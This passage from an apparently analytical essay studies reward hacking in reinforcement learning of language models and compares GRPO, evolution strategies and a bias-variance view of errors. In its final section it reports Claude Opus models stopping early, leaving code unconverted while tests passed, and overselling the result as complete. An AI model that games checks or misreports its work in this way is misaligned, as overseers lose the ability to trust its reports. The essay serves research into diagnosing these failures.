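| KL penalty | 44.2 | 24.2 | 72.4 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 41.0 | 75.7 | 67.8 |

Replacing the judge with a fixed rule raised the larger model's accuracy from 1.9% to 72.9% without any change to the algorithm, so the judge was the source of the problem. With the original judge, a regularised update raised accuracy to 67.8%. This update, unlike the original, departs from the gradient of the judge's score, and it helped for the same reason as MONA's bias. A developer who had tried only the regularised update might have wrongly concluded that the original gradient was misspecified.

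The length of the gradient may also be a warning sign. In the runs without a penalty, it grew as true accuracy began to fall, and a developer can measure it without knowing the correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues caution that gradient regularisation could favour a wrong behaviour that earns a steady high reward over a wide region of parameters. In that case, the warning sign would fail. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have.

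In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) replaced the policy gradient with an evolution strategy, which makes randomly altered copies of a model, scores them and moves the parameters towards the alterations that scored well. They used 30 copies at a time. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer briefly, and based the reward only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. If that shortest answer was "Red", any three characters would earn full marks.

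With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy never did, although it had no KL penalty and earned similar rewards (0.889 in one setting, compared with 0.867 for GRPO without a penalty). Its rewards also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.008, against at least 0.038 for GRPO. But each setting had only four runs, so a problem that affects a quarter of runs would go unseen about 32% of the time.

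The two methods differed in more than their estimators. The evolution strategy improves the average reward of many nearby models, so its updates are biased if the objective is the reward of the current model alone. It also scored each nearby model on its most likely answer, whereas GRPO sampled answers at random. Qiu and colleagues suggest that random sampling at every token gives GRPO more chances to find a hack, and that a model that has learned a hack rarely has neighbours that score equally well, but they acknowledge that they lack direct evidence for this. Like Ackermann and colleagues, they were testing their own method, so independent replication would make the result more convincing.

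### Systematic and inconsistent errors

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still ask it the same question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this to find out whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They split the error on each question into

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the proportion of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and close to 1 if its mistakes are inconsistent.

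Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family in mid-2025, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors were less consistent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers split each question's attempts into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were much less consistent, although about as accurate. The researchers call the link between long tasks and inconsistent errors their most robust finding.

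The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate test, small Transformers learned to imitate an algorithm that takes steps towards the lowest point of a curve. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so a greater share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

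Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. One reason to be cautious about this conclusion is that error-incoherence can rise simply because a model improves. If a model passes a software test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence (variance divided by error) is p. A model whose pass rate improves from 10% to 50% therefore also goes from 10% to 50% incoherent.

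Consistency is also weak evidence about a model's goals. A model may give the same wrong answer every time only because it learned a false date, and one that sabotages half its tasks would appear inconsistent. The method also needs a known correct answer, which excludes many open-ended tasks where misaligned goals might matter most. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that they didn't test what causes the inconsistency.

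### Do scattered answers come from scattered gradients?

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues measured how the answers of one finished model vary, whereas gradient variance describes how training updates vary. Either can occur without the other. Stopping the help-desk model's training after 66 steps with exact gradients leaves it looking up orders 90% of the time, so its answers vary even though its gradients had no sampling noise. Conversely, noisy updates can trap an agent on one bad action, which it then repeats consistently.

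Suppose four training runs start from the same model and differ only in their sampling. The finished models make the identity check 95%, 95%, 95% and 15% of the time. They should always make it, so the average error is 25%, which has three parts:

0.25 = 0.0625 (squared bias of the average over all runs) + 0.12 (variance between runs) + 0.0675 (variance within runs)

A developer who tested only the fourth model would find an error of 85% with an error-incoherence of 15%. The failure would look systematic, although it comes from an unlucky training run. The other three models seldom fail, and their error-incoherence is 95%.

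To test whether the two kinds of variance are linked, researchers could repeat such runs with small and large batches, then sample many answers from each finished model. If larger batches reduced only the variance between runs, gradient noise would affect which model training produces but would not explain why a single model answers inconsistently. If larger batches also made each model's answers more consistent, at the same average accuracy, that would be evidence of a link. Comparing long and short tasks would not be enough, because long tasks may both produce noisier gradients and give answers more opportunities to diverge.

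Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into departures from the training objective and flaws in the objective itself, much like the taxonomy's inner and outer misalignment. They did not measure the two separately, but they believe their tasks had little reward misspecification, and worry that it will dominate as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds.

### Models that oversell their work

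Redwood Research's account of misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is a harder case. On large, hard-to-check tasks, the models often stopped early and reported success. In one example, the account's author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model added new versions of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed, and the model described the result as an "additive approach". When asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

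The author mainly blames the way graders reward work that is hard to check, but also considers limited ability, penalties for length and the risk of running out of context (the amount of text a model can handle at once). These explanations predict different patterns in the training records, and they differ on which change would help.

| Explanation | What the training records would show | What should reduce overselling |
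|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | Oversold work scores at least as well as an honest report of the same work | Better grading |
| Biased gradient | Complete, honest work scores best, but the average update favours stopping early or overselling | An unbiased estimator with the same grades |
| Underfitting | Complete, honest work scores best and the average update favours it, but too weakly or noisily | More training on such tasks, or less noise |

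Similar causes can count as different kinds of error. A length penalty could encourage a model to stop early, which would be a flaw in the reward. GRPO's division by length could have a similar effect on successful answers, but this would be a bias in the gradient. The post does not identify the algorithm that Anthropic used.

The reported pattern best fits a flawed reward. Models tended to skip the parts of a task where failure would be obvious but success was hard to verify, and their reports almost always erred in their own favour. Noise alone should not bias errors in one direction. The models could also usually identify the missing work when asked, so they probably didn't leave it out of their reports because they were unable to notice it.

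Underfitting remains possible if the models already tended to oversell before reinforcement learning and training on hard-to-check tasks was too weak to remove the habit. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete, but the author attributes this mostly to its larger context, which lets it work longer before the problem appears, so the improvement is little evidence of whether more training would help.

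Neither the post nor the experiments by Li, Ackermann, Qiu, Hägele and their colleagues distinguish between the three explanations. The post covers only finished models. Its author tried checklists, separate reviewers and other changes to the instructions, which he estimates solved about 80% of one part of the problem and 50% of another. Such changes can make a model more useful, but they don't show how it acquired the habit.

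Anthropic could first search its training records for pairs of reports on equally incomplete work, one honest and one exaggerated, and compare their grades. If the exaggerated reports scored higher, the reward would be the source of the error. If the honest ones scored higher, Anthropic could then compute the average update from the same records and check whether it made honest reports more likely.
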